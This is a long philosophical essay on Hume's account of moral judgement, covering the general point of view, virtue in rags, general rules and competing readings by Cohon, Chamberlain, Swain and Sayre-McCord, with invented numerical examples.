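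This works well for felons, who would get a countryman's share of sympathy, but badly for enemy prisoners. Nationality is one of Loeb's groups, so a foreign prisoner counts for less even with a judge who has seen through all the propaganda.

In his notes, Loeb conceded that on a more consistent version of Hume's view, the general point of view would be that of the person judged. He called this result paradoxical and did not rely on it. It would be awkward here, since a judge who took the landlord's point of view would feel little for people the landlord never thinks about. Loeb also observed that Kelly's examples involve law, so Hume's theory of justice might impose duties that his account of benevolence does not.

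### Creatures too weak to make their resentment felt

Hume's theory of justice may offer less protection than Loeb hoped. In the moral *Enquiry*, Hume imagined rational creatures who live among us but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment (EPM 3.18). He thought our dealings with them could not be called society, because society supposes some degree of equality. The laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, he held, but we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing against our will.

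According to *Hume on Resentment*, the creatures can obey orders, give up possessions and resent their inferior status, but they are neither parties to the conventions that create rights and duties nor beneficiaries of them. They could be victims of injustice if they had the power to retaliate.

The creatures would fare better under the narrow circle, because they deal with their masters every day and so their misery counts when we judge a master's character. Hume called cruelty the most detested of all vices, because our pity for the sufferers turns into hatred of the person responsible (T 3.3.3.8). He could therefore condemn a cruel master without calling him unjust. But the creatures would have no right to better treatment, and would depend on their masters' kindness and on the disapproval of anyone who happened to notice.

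A secret prisoner can't make his resentment felt from his cell either, though he is not weak by nature. If his country can't retaliate for him, then on Hume's account of why people need justice, his captors have little reason to extend it to him, and he too would have to rely on their humanity.

### Humanity in place of the circle

Hume gave humanity a much larger role in the conclusion of the moral *Enquiry*. He asked which feelings could support a shared language of praise and blame, and set two requirements (EPM 9.5). People must have the feeling in common, so that they approve of the same object. The feeling must also extend to all mankind, so that the conduct of even the most remote people can please or displease us.

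Hume thought moral judgment requires a feeling that everyone shares and that extends to all people, however distant. Ambition is often much stronger than moral feeling, but it meets neither requirement. An event that satisfies one man's ambition may frustrate another's, and an ambitious man is indifferent to people too far away to help or hinder him. Hume thought only humanity, a concern for the good of others that everyone has in some degree, meets both. When we call a man vicious, we mean that his qualities tend to harm society, and we rely on our listeners to share this concern (EPM 9.6). The concern may be too weak "to move even a hand or finger" (EPM 9.4), but Hume needed it only to produce a cool preference for what serves mankind over what harms it.

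This deals with Kelly's puzzle about outsiders' traits more directly than Loeb did. Hume said that humanity makes everyone's character an object of praise or blame, so that a tyrant in any country or age displeases us once we consider the effects of his conduct (EPM 9.7). But the claim that we can judge everyone doesn't mean that everyone's interests count when we judge. To support the second claim, Hume relied on phrases such as "public good" and "pernicious to society", but a conqueror may be very useful to his own society.

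Hume's best reply is at EPM 9.8, where he wrote that conduct which pleases him by touching his humanity also wins "the applause of all mankind". The conquered would not applaud, so on this test the conqueror's usefulness to his own nation isn't enough. Yet Hume still used the old phrases elsewhere in the conclusion. One of Cleanthes's admirers speaks of everyone who has any "intercourse" with Cleanthes (EPM 9.2), and Hume summed up merit as what is useful or agreeable to the person himself or to others "who have any intercourse with him" (EPM 9.13). He gave the shared standpoint a new basis but did not clearly say that outsiders' interests count in full.

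Commentators also disagree about what humanity is. Ben-Moshe considers whether it is the extended sympathy of the *Treatise* or benevolence, and objects that neither is the same in everyone. Hume could answer that people need to share only the direction of the feeling. Someone who cares warmly about strangers and someone who barely cares will both prefer that the strangers do well, as long as nothing of their own is at stake. That is enough for them to agree about a trait that only does harm. But when a trait helps some people and harms others, two spectators who wish everybody well can still disagree, because they may weigh the people affected differently.

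### A loyal official

Suppose an official called Hollis, who works in the capital, sets the grain tax for a province several weeks' journey away. He is devoted to his minister and generous to his staff. After a bad harvest he keeps the tax high because the minister needs the money, and the villagers go hungry. For comparison, suppose twenty people around Hollis each gain 6 from his character, a total of 120, and 1,000 villagers each lose 10, a total of 10,000. Hume never proposed adding up feelings in this way.

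If the circle contains only the people who know Hollis, the total is +120 and he is admirable. On Loeb's reading, the villagers also count for something. If each has a hundredth of a colleague's weight, they subtract 100 from the total, and Hollis is still slightly admirable at +20. If there were 1,500 villagers, they would subtract 150, and he would be slightly vicious at −30. The verdict depends on the exact weight, but Loeb only says which groups weigh more than others.

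A defender of the *Treatise* could reply that taxing people is a way of having dealings with them. Ben-Moshe, for instance, includes the citizens of a country among the circles of its ruler. The villagers would then count in full, the total would be −9,880, and Hollis would be vicious. That verdict is much more plausible, but the reply makes the "narrow circle" very wide. If the circle includes a thousand strangers whom Hollis taxes, it is hard to see why it should leave out the traders who go bankrupt when the villagers stop buying, or anyone else he affects.

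In the *Enquiry*, a judge can reach the same verdict without widening the circle, by asking whether Hollis's character is useful to the public. The total is again −9,880 if "the public" includes the province and everyone in it counts equally, but Hume stated neither assumption outright.

The total still isn't a complete judgement of Hollis, because Hume judged people by their traits, and loyalty is usually useful in an official. Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that benevolence gives a just direction to a man's other qualities, and that without it courage and ambition are fit only to make "a tyrant and public robber" (T 3.3.3.3). The same is true of loyalty, since a loyal man can serve a bad minister as faithfully as a good one. So a judge can agree with the staff that Hollis is loyal and generous, and still condemn him for caring so little about the people who pay the tax.

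The judge has to know about the villagers to reach this verdict. Hume said that he would feel repugnance at barbarous behaviour in any country if someone described it to him (EPM 9.7). The people who know Hollis best have never been to the province, and they would call him a kind man.

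## Why does Hume say that virtue in rags is still virtue?

Hollis and the landlord both affect other people. Hume also considered a man whose good character affects nobody, because he is alone in a dungeon or a desert (T 3.3.1.19). People still love such a man for his qualities. "Virtue in rags is still virtue", Hume wrote, and he saw that this could be an objection to his own theory. If we approve of kindness because we share, by sympathy, the pleasure it gives to others, our approval seems to need that pleasure. We value a means for the sake of its end, so a means that never reaches its end should get no value from it. The man in the desert has no narrow circle whose pleasure a spectator could share, so by this reasoning his kindness is worthless.

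Hume could answer the objection about distance by saying that every theory of moral feeling faced the same difficulty, but he couldn't say that here. Hutcheson held that a moral sense makes us approve of benevolence directly, so he could reply that the man in the desert is benevolent. Only someone who traces approval to benefits, as Hume does, has to explain why we still approve of a man whose virtue no longer benefits anyone.

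### The house where nobody will live

Hume began his answer with beauty (T 3.3.1.20). A house designed with great judgement for the comfort of its occupants pleases us, even if we know that nobody will ever live in it. Fertile land pleases us when it has no inhabitants, and we call a strong, well-built man handsome even if he will spend his life in prison. Each is complete in itself and lacks only something outside it. Imagining the comfort the house would give pleases us, even though we don't believe that anyone is enjoying it. Hume thought that the imagination has passions of its own, which need less liveliness than belief does. When we consider a kind man, "the imagination passes easily from the cause to the effect", and we feel some of the pleasure that kindness usually brings.

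This extends Hume's account of sympathy. The onlooker at the surgical operation infers a fear that the patient has, but the admirer of the empty house responds to a comfort that nobody has. Hume supports the extension with an example readers can test on themselves: a sentence that is hard to pronounce is unpleasant even to someone reading it silently, because he imagines the discomfort of saying it aloud (T 3.3.1.22).

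Feelings of this sort have limited power over conduct. Hume observed that a building that looks about to fall seems ugly even to people who are sure it is sound, but their uneasiness is unlike the fear of someone standing under a wall he believes unsafe (T 3.3.1.23). Someone may dislike a house because it is inconvenient for its owner and still refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. Hume used this to explain how people who do little for strangers can approve of virtue everywhere. Such feelings can also exist alongside contrary ones, as when we admire an enemy city's fortifications but wish them destroyed.

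### The man in the iron cage

Hume thought that we move from a trait to its usual effect by general rules, which he had explained in Book 1 of the *Treatise*. Once we have often seen one thing accompany another, the first brings the second to mind before we have time to reflect (T 1.3.13.8). The habit also operates, less strongly, in cases that are merely similar. Most causes come with a mixture of circumstances, some essential to the effect and others accidental. If the accidental ones are numerous, striking and often present, they can make us think of the effect even when the essential ones are missing (T 1.3.13.9).

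Hume illustrates this with a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage (T 1.3.13.10). He knows from experience that the iron will hold him, but he trembles when he looks down. He associates great height so closely with falling that he vividly imagines the fall. This frightens him, and the fear makes the idea more vivid. Chamberlain, in *Hume's "General Rules"*, suggests that fear keeps the man's eyes on the ground, so that each look renews the idea of falling. If he looks at the bars instead, and remembers other things that iron has held up, he will become more confident of his safety. But he can't stop the idea of falling from coming back.

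Chamberlain groups virtue in rags with other cases from the *Treatise* in which people respond to something's usual effect even though they know the effect is absent. We esteem a rich woman because wealth usually brings happiness, though we know she is too bad-tempered to enjoy hers (T 2.1.6.8). We feel embarrassed for a man who is making a fool of himself, though he feels no embarrassment (T 2.2.7.5).

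These comparisons are awkward for Hume, because the man in the cage has nothing to fear. Hume also held that general rules are the source of prejudice (T 1.3.13.7). Someone who has decided that Irishmen lack wit will go on thinking so even when an Irishman's conversation amuses him. If the same kind of habit makes us approve of the man in the desert, we need a reason to think this approval isn't a prejudice too.

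Part of the answer lies in Hume's account of how people correct such habits. We learn from experience which inferences are reliable, and so learn to separate accidental circumstances from real causes. Wise people use this knowledge to reject hasty associations (T 1.3.13.11–12). The man in the cage should ignore the height and consider the iron that supports him, and a listener should ignore the speaker's nationality and consider his jokes. A kind prisoner's dungeon is decisive when we ask whether anybody now benefits from his kindness, but it is accidental when we ask what sort of man he is, so we should ignore it in judging his character.

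Hume therefore needs a reason for judging the man rather than the benefits he produces. He gives much the same reason as he gave for correcting for distance, which is that our verdict would otherwise change with the man's fortune while the man stayed the same (T 3.3.1.21). He could have added that the prisoner may one day be free to benefit others.

General rules can also work against a poor man. Someone who has mostly seen rags on thieves will think of theft when he sees rags, and he will esteem a man in a good coat before hearing anything about him. The spectator's habit of crediting a kind man with the usual effects of kindness helps the prisoner only once the spectator knows that he is kind.

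### Luck

Hume admitted that luck still affects how we feel. When good fortune allows a good disposition to do some actual good, the spectator feels a stronger pleasure and a livelier sympathy, "and yet we do not say that it is more virtuous" (T 3.3.1.21). So general rules are only part of his answer. They explain why the man in the desert gets any approval, but not why we rate him as highly as an equally kind man who feeds a town, since the town's real happiness adds to whatever the imagination supplies. To explain the equal rating, Hume relied on correction, as he had with the servant and Brutus. (On Chamberlain's reading we need no correction, because general rules give the two men equal approval from the start.)

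Hume's correction removes only the luck that lies outside a person's character. He counted "a blundering understanding" among the imperfections of a character (T 3.3.1.24), so a well-meaning man who always misjudges what people need is not an example of virtue in rags. The man may have no more control over his poor judgement than the prisoner has over the walls of his cell, but Hume is assessing what people are like, whether or not they can help it.

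### Outcome and tendency

Suppose Edmund helps anyone he finds in trouble, and he could find himself in any of ten equally common settings. In nine of them, somebody gains 10 from his help. The table gives three possibilities for the tenth. The last column shows the effect of his help in most settings.

| What happens in the tenth setting | Outcome in the tenth setting | Average over all ten settings | Usual effect |
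|---|---|---|---|
| Edmund is alone on an island | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Edmund rescues a man who then robs a neighbour | −30 | 6 | 10 |
| Edmund rescues a man who brings plague to the town | −200 | −11 | 10 |

Edmund's neighbour Giles helps nobody and scores 0 in every setting. If we judge by the outcome in the tenth setting, Edmund is no better than Giles on the island and much worse after the robbery. If we judge by tendency, Edmund is better than Giles in both cases, as Hume wanted.

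The plague shows that a trait's "tendency" could mean either its average effect or its usual effect. Edmund's readiness to help does more harm on average than Giles's indifference, but it usually does good. Hume's psychology suggests that spectators will respond to the usual effect, because habit leads the mind to what generally happens, and he wrote that "the seeming tendencies of objects affect the mind" (T 3.3.1.23). They may therefore go on approving of Edmund even if rare disasters outweigh all the good he does.

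In the moral *Enquiry*, however, Hume thought we should revise our approval when experience teaches us more about a practice's effects (EPM 2.17). People naturally praise giving to beggars until they notice that it encourages idleness. They condemned luxury as the source of corruption in government until some writers argued that it encourages industry and the arts. The ancients praised killing tyrants because it removed some oppressors and seemed to frighten the rest, but history has shown that it makes princes more suspicious and cruel (EPM 2.19). Hume's example of an assassin people should no longer imitate is Brutus, whom he had called a renowned patriot in the *Treatise*. So he would presumably want us to count Edmund's rare disasters once we know about them, however faintly we feel them.

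### Which circumstances are normal?

The example depends on a list of ten equally common settings, and Hume never explained how to draw one up. In a plague year, the disastrous setting might account for five cases in ten. The average would then be (5 × 10 − 5 × 200)/10 = −95, and Edmund's readiness to help would be a serious vice, though he is the same man. Hume separated disposition from fortune to stop verdicts from changing with circumstances. But they change with circumstances again if we have to decide which ones to use in measuring a disposition.

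The comparison with the house doesn't help. A house with thick walls and small windows is well designed for a Scottish winter but badly designed for Jamaica. Its parts are good or bad only for people living in some particular climate, so we can't tell whether it is a good house by examining them alone.

Hume's most natural reply is that normal circumstances are the ones people usually meet. This fits his psychology, since habits come from repeated experience. But spectators have different experiences, and one who grew up during a plague will have learned to associate open doors with death. Spectators could remove much of this difference by pooling what they know, with the help of history. Still, frequency does not seem to settle everything. If a tyrant put most of his subjects in solitary cells, kindness would rarely help anyone, but people would hardly conclude that it had stopped being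 a virtue.

Hume could also describe the trait more precisely, as he did with gifts to beggars, where he demoted only "that species of charity" (EPM 2.18). An Edmund who would stop to check a stranger for fever has a different trait from one who would not, and only the careless Edmund does badly in a plague year.

This reply works only if we limit how finely we may divide traits. Otherwise we could invent a trait called "kindness in a dungeon", which never helps anybody, and virtue in rags would not be virtue. Hume wanted verdicts that stay the same when a person's situation changes, so we should distinguish traits by differences in the person, such as whether he would notice a fever, and not by differences in what happens to him. This rules out "kindness in a dungeon", but two careful spectators could still disagree about how much weight to give to plague years.

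### Why justice is different

Hume thinks every act of kindness does some good unless circumstances prevent it, but not every act of justice does (T 3.3.1.12). A court may take money from a poor man and give it to a rich one, or hand a hard worker's earnings to a wastrel. Such an act is just, but its effect is bad even though no accident has interfered.

Hume thought that if we looked at court cases one at a time, humanity would be as likely to favour breaking the rules as keeping them. Suppose a court hears a hundred cases, and enforcing the rules does 5 units of good in fifty of them and 5 units of harm in the other fifty. The average is 0, so by the method that favoured Edmund, justice would have no merit. But people lend money and plant crops because they can rely on the court, and this might be worth 1,000 units to the town. That benefit comes from the whole scheme and depends on nearly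 everyone keeping to it. An honest man in a country of thieves therefore gives nobody this security, though a kind man there still does good to whomever he helps.

Hume recognised that approval of justice is also harder to explain by sympathy, because particular things move the imagination more than general ones (T 3.3.1.13). A spectator in court sees the poor man lose his money but doesn't see the town's security. Yet people approve of a debtor who repays a miser or a "seditious bigot" (T 3.2.2.22). Chamberlain thinks Hume's answer about virtue in rags explains this too, because we associate honesty with its usual benefits even when a particular repayment does harm.

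Justice is in one respect easier to judge than kindness, because the rule that people must repay their debts already settles which acts count as showing the same trait. So a debtor can't claim that his trait is repaying everyone except misers. But there is no agreed rule about how much Edmund should risk for a stranger, or whether he should open his door in a plague year.

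## What is a moral judgement when the words are corrected and the feeling is not?

Hume admitted that a kind man who feeds a town moves us more than an equally kind man in a dungeon, though we call them equally virtuous. He said much the same about distance. Experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, he wrote, or at least "our language, where the sentiments are more stubborn and inalterable" (T 3.3.1.16). People seldom "heartily love" what is far away and doesn't benefit them, and they rarely pardon anyone who opposes their interests, however justified he is (T 3.3.1.18). These corrections "regulate our abstract notions", and we consider only them when we judge degrees of virtue, but our passions don't always follow them (T 3.3.1.21).

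So the master may sincerely call Brutus a better man than his servant and still feel much more warmly towards the servant. This makes it hard to say what his judgement is, because Hume held that approving of a character is having a certain feeling about it. If the master's feelings favour the servant, he seems not to have made the judgement he stated.

### Feelings that never reach the heart

Hume explained part of this gap by distinguishing the heart from the imagination. A feeling must "touch the heart" to control our passions, he wrote, but it "need not extend beyond the imagination" to influence our taste (T 3.3.1.23). Taste here is the capacity to be pleased or displeased by beauty and character. This explains why I can call a man's house bad yet refuse him a shilling to rebuild it. I imagine his inconvenience vividly enough to judge the house, but not enough to help him.

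A besieger's admiration for the enemy's fortifications doesn't weaken his wish to see them destroyed, because he admires the protection that strong walls usually give the people inside, while his wish comes from being outside these ones.

The master may similarly feel a fondness for his servant that touches his heart and an admiration for Brutus that stays in his imagination. If so, he has a feeling that matches his words, though it has little influence on how he spends his money. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hume also allowed that we sometimes correct our language without correcting the feeling.

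### Cohon's two difficulties

Rachel Cohon argues that the general point of view seems to create two difficulties for Hume's theory, one of which concerns reason. The master has never met Brutus, so he works out from history and experience how he would feel if he did. This is an inference from causes to effects, which Hume counted as the work of reason. If the moral judgement is the conclusion of this inference, then reason produces moral judgements, and Hume argued at length that it doesn't.

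The other difficulty is that Hume held that passions represent nothing, so correcting them can't make them more accurate, as correcting a map can. The master can't say that his feelings will be truer to Brutus if he imagines him nearby. Hume's stated reason for taking up the general point of view was that we would otherwise keep contradicting one another, but Cohon finds it hard to see why we would. If I am fond of someone and you aren't, we have not contradicted each other.

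Her solution is that when we consider a trait of someone's character from the general point of view, we always actually feel approbation or disapprobation, and at the same time form a causal belief about how much love or hatred, pride or humility, the trait will produce. The feeling may merge with the one we already had or exist alongside it. Only the belief comes from reason and can be accurate or inaccurate.

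On this account, the contradictions that worried Hume are between beliefs. Suppose a master, out of pure fondness for his servant, writes a neighbour a reference promising that any household will love the man. The cook, who has quarrelled with the servant, tells the neighbour that everyone will hate the man. The master's fondness doesn't contradict the cook's dislike, but their predictions conflict, and the neighbour will choose badly if he relies on the wrong one. The master and the cook would both predict better if they set aside their own relations with the servant.

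Hume's text gives Cohon some support. He wrote that, for mental qualities, we should treat virtue and "the power of producing love or pride" as equivalent (T 3.3.1.3). A claim that someone is virtuous therefore implies a claim about what his qualities cause.

The solution's doubtful claim is that we feel something every time we make a moral judgement. A magistrate trying his fortieth thief of the week may judge him as bad as the first and feel nothing but tiredness. Cohon could reply that the magistrate has a calm feeling he hasn't noticed, since Hume said that calm passions are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling" (T 2.3.3.8). But the only effect here is the verdict, which the feeling was supposed to explain.

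### A belief about what one would feel

The magistrate is easier to understand if a moral judgement is a belief. Hume came close to saying so when he wrote that blaming an ancient crime as much as a recent one means that "we know from reflection" how it would affect us if it happened nearby (T 3.3.1.18). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes two versions of this reading. In the first, the judge describes the feelings that a spectator has, or would have from the common point of view. In the second, he attributes to a trait a tendency to produce such feelings.

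Swain (1992), in *Passionate Objectivity*, answers the objection that a belief about feelings has the wrong subject, since the master meant to talk about Brutus and not about himself. Someone who calls a coat red relies on how it looks to him and allows for the light, but he is still describing the coat. Similarly, a judge who has allowed for his own situation is describing a quality of the person he judges. Swain argues that virtues share more than the approval they cause, because they are all lasting qualities of mind that generally benefit or please people. Our feelings let us detect these qualities before we know what they have in common.

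The main evidence against the belief reading is Hume's statement that "we do not infer a character to be virtuous because it pleases" (T 3.1.2.3). He continued that in feeling that it pleases, we in effect feel that it is virtuous. A judge who works out what he would feel is making the kind of inference that Hume seems to rule out.

One reply is that Hume was describing how people first come to distinguish virtue from vice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some interpreters hold that once a person has the idea of virtue from experience, he can reach particular moral conclusions by inference. Cohon's account of that idea makes this plausible. Swanton reports in *Hume's Morality* that Cohon argues we can copy moral feelings into ideas that can be true. A man in a dark room can think that his coat is red because he has seen red before, and the tired magistrate can think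 that a theft is vicious because he has disapproved of theft before. A person who had never felt disapproval, or a machine that had learned only the vocabulary, would have the word but not the idea.

On the belief reading, it also matters whose feelings the belief is about. Cohon discusses homosexuality, which most people in Hume's day found disagreeable. She thinks that a spectator who sympathised with these people would disapprove too, and that Hume would therefore have to call it a vice. Swanton replies that Hume could deny authority to a feeling that comes from prejudice or religious superstition. Swanton's is the better view of what Hume should say, but it changes the content of the belief. The judge now has to decide which feelings come from prejudice, as well as predict what people would feel after setting aside distance and interest.

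### A calm passion

Hume's remarks about "reason" support a different reading. When people can't love a distant benefactor or forgive a justified opponent, they say that reason requires impartiality and that their passions don't follow it. Hume thought this "reason" was "a general calm determination of the passions, founded on some distant view" (T 3.3.1.18). On this reading, the master's judgement is a calm passion that he feels now. It conflicts with his fondness for the servant, and he mistakes this conflict between two passions for one between thought and feeling.

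This reading fits what Hume wrote about approbation. He called it "nothing but a fainter and more imperceptible love" (T 3.3.5.1), and he held that a calm passion need not be a weak one. The same good causes a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is remote (T 2.3.4.1), but the calm passion sometimes decides what a person does, which Hume called strength of mind (T 2.3.3.10). A man who turns down a third glass of wine because he has to work in the morning may crave the wine strongly and feel no agitation about the morning.

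A calm passion can't be the whole of a judgement, however, because a judgement has to be about somebody. Cohon (2019), in *Moral Sentiments in Hume and Adam Smith*, examines how Hume could meet this requirement. Hume held that a passion contains no idea of its object, so my anger is directed at Andrew only in the sense that it makes me think of him. But if Andrew was wearing a knitted cap when he lied to me, my anger may make me think of the cap too, and I am not angry with the cap. Something more than the thoughts that follow my anger must direct it at Andrew, and the obvious candidate is a belief about what he did.

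Feeling and belief may also contribute differently to a moral judgement. Swain observes that correction usually changes how much virtue we attribute to someone, and seldom whether we attribute any. The master already approves of both Brutus and the servant, and only has to compare them. His approval can come from his feelings, and his ranking from his belief about how he would feel if both were equally distant.

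Swain finds one kind of case in Hume, our blame of people who oppose our interests, where reflection changes more than the degree of the feeling. A merchant who blames a rival for taking his customers can reflect, in the words of a footnote to the *Enquiry*'s conclusion, "that any man, in the same situation, would do the same". He then withdraws the blame altogether. In reflecting this way, he holds his rival to a standard he accepts for himself, rather than considering how he would feel from some other position.

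### Shared words and Chamberlain's argument

Hume also described moral words as "the terms expressive of our liking or dislike", which we use as if we always kept one point of view (T 3.3.1.16). This suggests that a moral judgement expresses an attitude in a shared language. Simon Blackburn and others think that moral evaluations, as Hume understands them, state no facts. But it is hard to identify the attitude they express. The master likes his servant more than he likes Brutus, yet he does not call the servant more laudable, so "laudable" does not express his strongest liking.

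Chamberlain proposes that moral words express only calm sentiments that never vary with distance. His argument that they never vary relies on Hume's claim that detailed ideas cause violent passions and vague ones cause calm passions. Hume's example was a vote in Athens on a secret plan (T 2.3.6.4). The citizens knew only that the plan would benefit them greatly and that it was unjust, and they rejected it. Hume thought they would have found it much more tempting if they could have pictured the benefit.

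Chamberlain applies this to character. If I think of a woman's kindness only as a case of benevolence, I have a general notion of it, which produces calm approval. The notion is the same whether she lives in Canton or next door, so the approval is too. If I think about her particular kindness to my sick mother, I have a detailed idea of it and also feel a violent love or gratitude.

Hume's comparison of two Roman historians fits this account well (EPM 5.34). Suetonius relates the crimes of Nero and Tiberius coldly, while Tacitus makes the reader see their victims. Hume thought that either historian could convince us that the emperors were depraved, but that we would feel very differently reading each. Chamberlain can say that readers of both feel the same calm disapproval, and that only readers of Tacitus also feel indignation.

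If Chamberlain is right, Cohon's difficulties disappear. The judge doesn't have to infer what he would feel, because he already feels it, and nobody has to explain how a corrected feeling could be more accurate, because nobody corrects a moral feeling. But several passages in the *Treatise* count against him (T 3.3.1.15, 16, 18 and 21). In the plainest, Hume wrote that approval comes from a "moral taste" and from sentiments of pleasure or disgust, and that "those sentiments, whence-ever they are deriv'd, must vary" with distance (T 3.3.1.15).

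Chamberlain's reading also makes Hume's concession about language hard to understand. Hume wrote that we learn to correct our sentiments, or *at least* our language. He clearly saw changing the language as a fallback for when we can't change the feeling, but on Chamberlain's account we only ever choose the right language.

Chamberlain rests his case on the *Enquiry*, but even there he has to explain away two statements. Hume wrote that "judgment" corrects the inequalities of our emotions (EPM 5.41), which sounds like the work of reason. Chamberlain replies that Hume was speaking loosely, since Hume later observed that people wrongly credit reason with decisions that come from calm passions (EPM 6.15). This is a good reply, because Hume said the same thing about "reason" in the *Treatise*. In a footnote to EPM 5.42, Hume also wrote that a small benefit to our friends excites more lively "sentiments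 of love and approbation" than a great benefit to a distant country. Chamberlain takes Hume to mean only violent feelings. This reply is much weaker, because Hume put approbation next to love and said that nearness makes both livelier.

A defender of the shared-words reading could say, without assuming uniform feelings, that the master expresses a commitment, for example to honour Brutus above the servant and to criticise himself if he gives someone a public office out of fondness. This fits the master's behaviour, but it isn't clear what such a commitment would be in Hume's psychology, which has only impressions and ideas. The nearest thing is a habit of judging as if from one position, and a habit can persist after the feeling that started it has gone.

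### Which judgements can move people to act?

Hume's argument against the rationalists depended on the claim that morality influences conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument seems to need a stronger claim, that moral evaluations move us without any further passion, and that Hume didn't support it. A moral feeling too weak to make a man give up a shilling is awkward evidence for that stronger claim.

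The belief reading has the most trouble here. Hume allowed that beliefs can produce desires, but only beliefs about pleasure or pain (T 1.3.10.3). The master knows that he will never meet Brutus, so his belief about how he would feel near Brutus gives him no prospect of either. Such a belief has more influence when it is about oneself. Hume observed that a man is mortified to hear that his breath stinks, though the smell doesn't bother him (T 3.3.1.26). A thief who believes that any fair spectator would detest him might likewise give up stealing. But this shows only that people dislike being detested. Radcliffe (2006), however, argues that Hume's philosophy of mind allows a moral judgement to be a belief and still motivate by itself.

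If the judgement is a calm passion, it is connected to action more closely, but still indirectly. Cohon argues that approbation evaluates a person and is not an impulse to do anything. She admires the sprinter Florence Griffith Joyner without wanting to be like her, or even to run. But Hume thought that love brings a desire for the loved person's happiness (T 3.3.1.31). He also said of a stranger whose skill in business he esteemed that he would "rather do him a service than another" (T 3.3.1.25). So approval can lead to action through goodwill.

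Corrected language that expresses no feeling would have very little influence. Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that our general moral notions are "sufficient for discourse", even when our feelings do not agree with them, and that they serve our purposes in company, in the pulpit, on the stage and in the schools (T 3.3.3.2). When he reused the sentence in the *Enquiry*, he added that moral distinctions have "a considerable influence" (EPM 5.42).

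He had already made a bolder claim in the *Treatise*. The interests of the person judged and his associates touch us more faintly than our own, he wrote, but because they are more constant and universal, they counterbalance our own "even in practice" (T 3.3.1.30). A faint feeling can decide a matter if many people share it and few have any reason to resist it, so this claim can be consistent with his remark that we can seldom bring ourselves to be impartial. Suppose a guild of a hundred members votes on whether to keep a treasurer who has been cheating a distant charity. Ten members owe him favours, ten have grudges against him, and eighty have nothing at stake. Everyone disapproves of the cheating, but so faintly that any favour outweighs it. The ten who owe him favours vote to keep him, and the other ninety vote him out.

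The eighty could not have decided the vote with only a belief about how they would feel if they lived near the charity. To vote against the treasurer, they had to care a little about the cheating now. So some present feeling, however calm, has to be part of the judgement if morality is to have the influence that Hume claimed for it. The feeling can be weak, and most of the eighty would have kept their money if the charity had asked them for a shilling each.

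## Is the general point of view a social convention or the view of an ideal observer?

The guild got rid of its treasurer because ninety members disapproved of cheating and had no strong reason to keep him. But a community can also unite in disapproving of people who have done nothing wrong. Communities in Hume's day disapproved of homosexuality, and Cohon and Swanton disagree about whether Hume would have to call it a vice.

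Suppose Thomas and Luke, who are lovers, keep a bookshop in an eighteenth-century town where nearly everyone finds homosexuality disgusting. A neighbour who wants to judge them from the general point of view sets aside his own disgust and sympathises with the people who deal with the two men. But those people are disgusted too, so sympathising with them makes him feel disgust again.

The men's happiness counts in their favour, because Hume gives weight to what is agreeable to the person himself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each man gains 20 from the relationship and each disgusted neighbour loses 2. On a street with ten such neighbours the total is 40 − 20 = +20 and the men would be virtuous, but on a street with thirty it is 40 − 60 = −20 and they would be vicious.

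Whether Hume has to accept this depends on what kind of standpoint he had in mind. Sayre-McCord points out that Hume distinguished what people happen to approve of from what merits approval. On his reading, it is correct to call a trait a virtue if and only if it would win approval from the appropriate point of view. Some philosophers think this point of view belongs to a perfect judge, but Sayre-McCord thinks ordinary people settled on it because they needed a standpoint they could share.

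### A judge who knows everything

The best-known account of a perfect moral judge comes from the American philosopher Roderick Firth, in his 1952 article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". Firth held that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. His ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine them all. The observer is also consistent, has no stake in the matter and is free of passions such as jealousy. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because the observer's reactions are supposed to explain what moral facts are. He thought any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God".

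Many readers, including Firth and John Rawls, have found an ideal observer in Hume. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, admits that the temptation to read him this way is almost irresistible. Hume defined virtue by the approval of "a spectator" (EPM App1.10), and he can hardly have meant any spectator, however ignorant or spiteful. He called vice whatever gives uneasiness "upon the general survey" (T 3.2.2.24). He also wrote that we must know all the circumstances of a case before we blame or approve (EPM App1.11).

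Hume's corrections seem to lead to such a judge as well. He told us to discount our distance from a person, our own interest and our present mood. If these influences distort a moral judgment, so do ignorance and lack of imagination, and it seems arbitrary to stop before removing every distortion. Someone who had removed them all would be much like Firth's observer.

On this reading, everyone in the town can be wrong about Thomas and Luke, because the observer's reaction sets the standard, however many neighbours are disgusted. The observer would also know things the neighbours don't, such as how much fear the men live with in a country where sodomy is a capital crime.

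But if the observer approves and disapproves through sympathy, as Hume's spectators do, he will imagine the neighbours' disgust as vividly as the men's fear. He will side with the men only if their happiness and suffering outweigh the disgust, or if he gives no weight to displeasure that comes from prejudice. Neither the qualities on Firth's list nor impartiality between the men and their neighbours requires him to ignore such displeasure.

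### A standpoint within reach

Sayre-McCord thinks Hume had good reason not to make a perfect judge the standard. Hume said people take up the general point of view because they would otherwise keep contradicting one another. But, as Sayre-McCord notes, two people can contradict each other about whether someone is virtuous only once they share a standard for the word, so the wish to avoid contradiction can't be their reason for adopting the standard. He thinks the original problem was practical conflict, which unselfish people have too. If two parents each object to how the other treats their child, both may be acting purely out of sympathy with a child.

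To settle such conflicts, people need a standard that gives everyone the same answer and that everyone can apply. Raw feelings are easy to consult but differ from person to person. Nobody can consult the ideal observer, even though its verdict is the same for everyone. In a passage quoted in Kawall (2006), *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Sayre-McCord argues that our estimates of the observer's reaction will differ "in exactly the way" our judgements of the actual effects differ. If you think Hollis's grain tax saved the kingdom and I think it ruined a province for nothing, we will also disagree about what an all-knowing judge would think of Hollis, so appealing to the judge only repeats our disagreement.

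On this reading, Hume deliberately limited the standpoint to how a type of character usually affects the people around someone who has it, because ordinary people can find that out. As a compromise, Blackburn suggested to Sayre-McCord that the ideal observer could also respond to the effects of a type of character rather than to every actual consequence of one person's character. This observer's responses would be easier to predict, but we would still have to estimate the effects on everybody.

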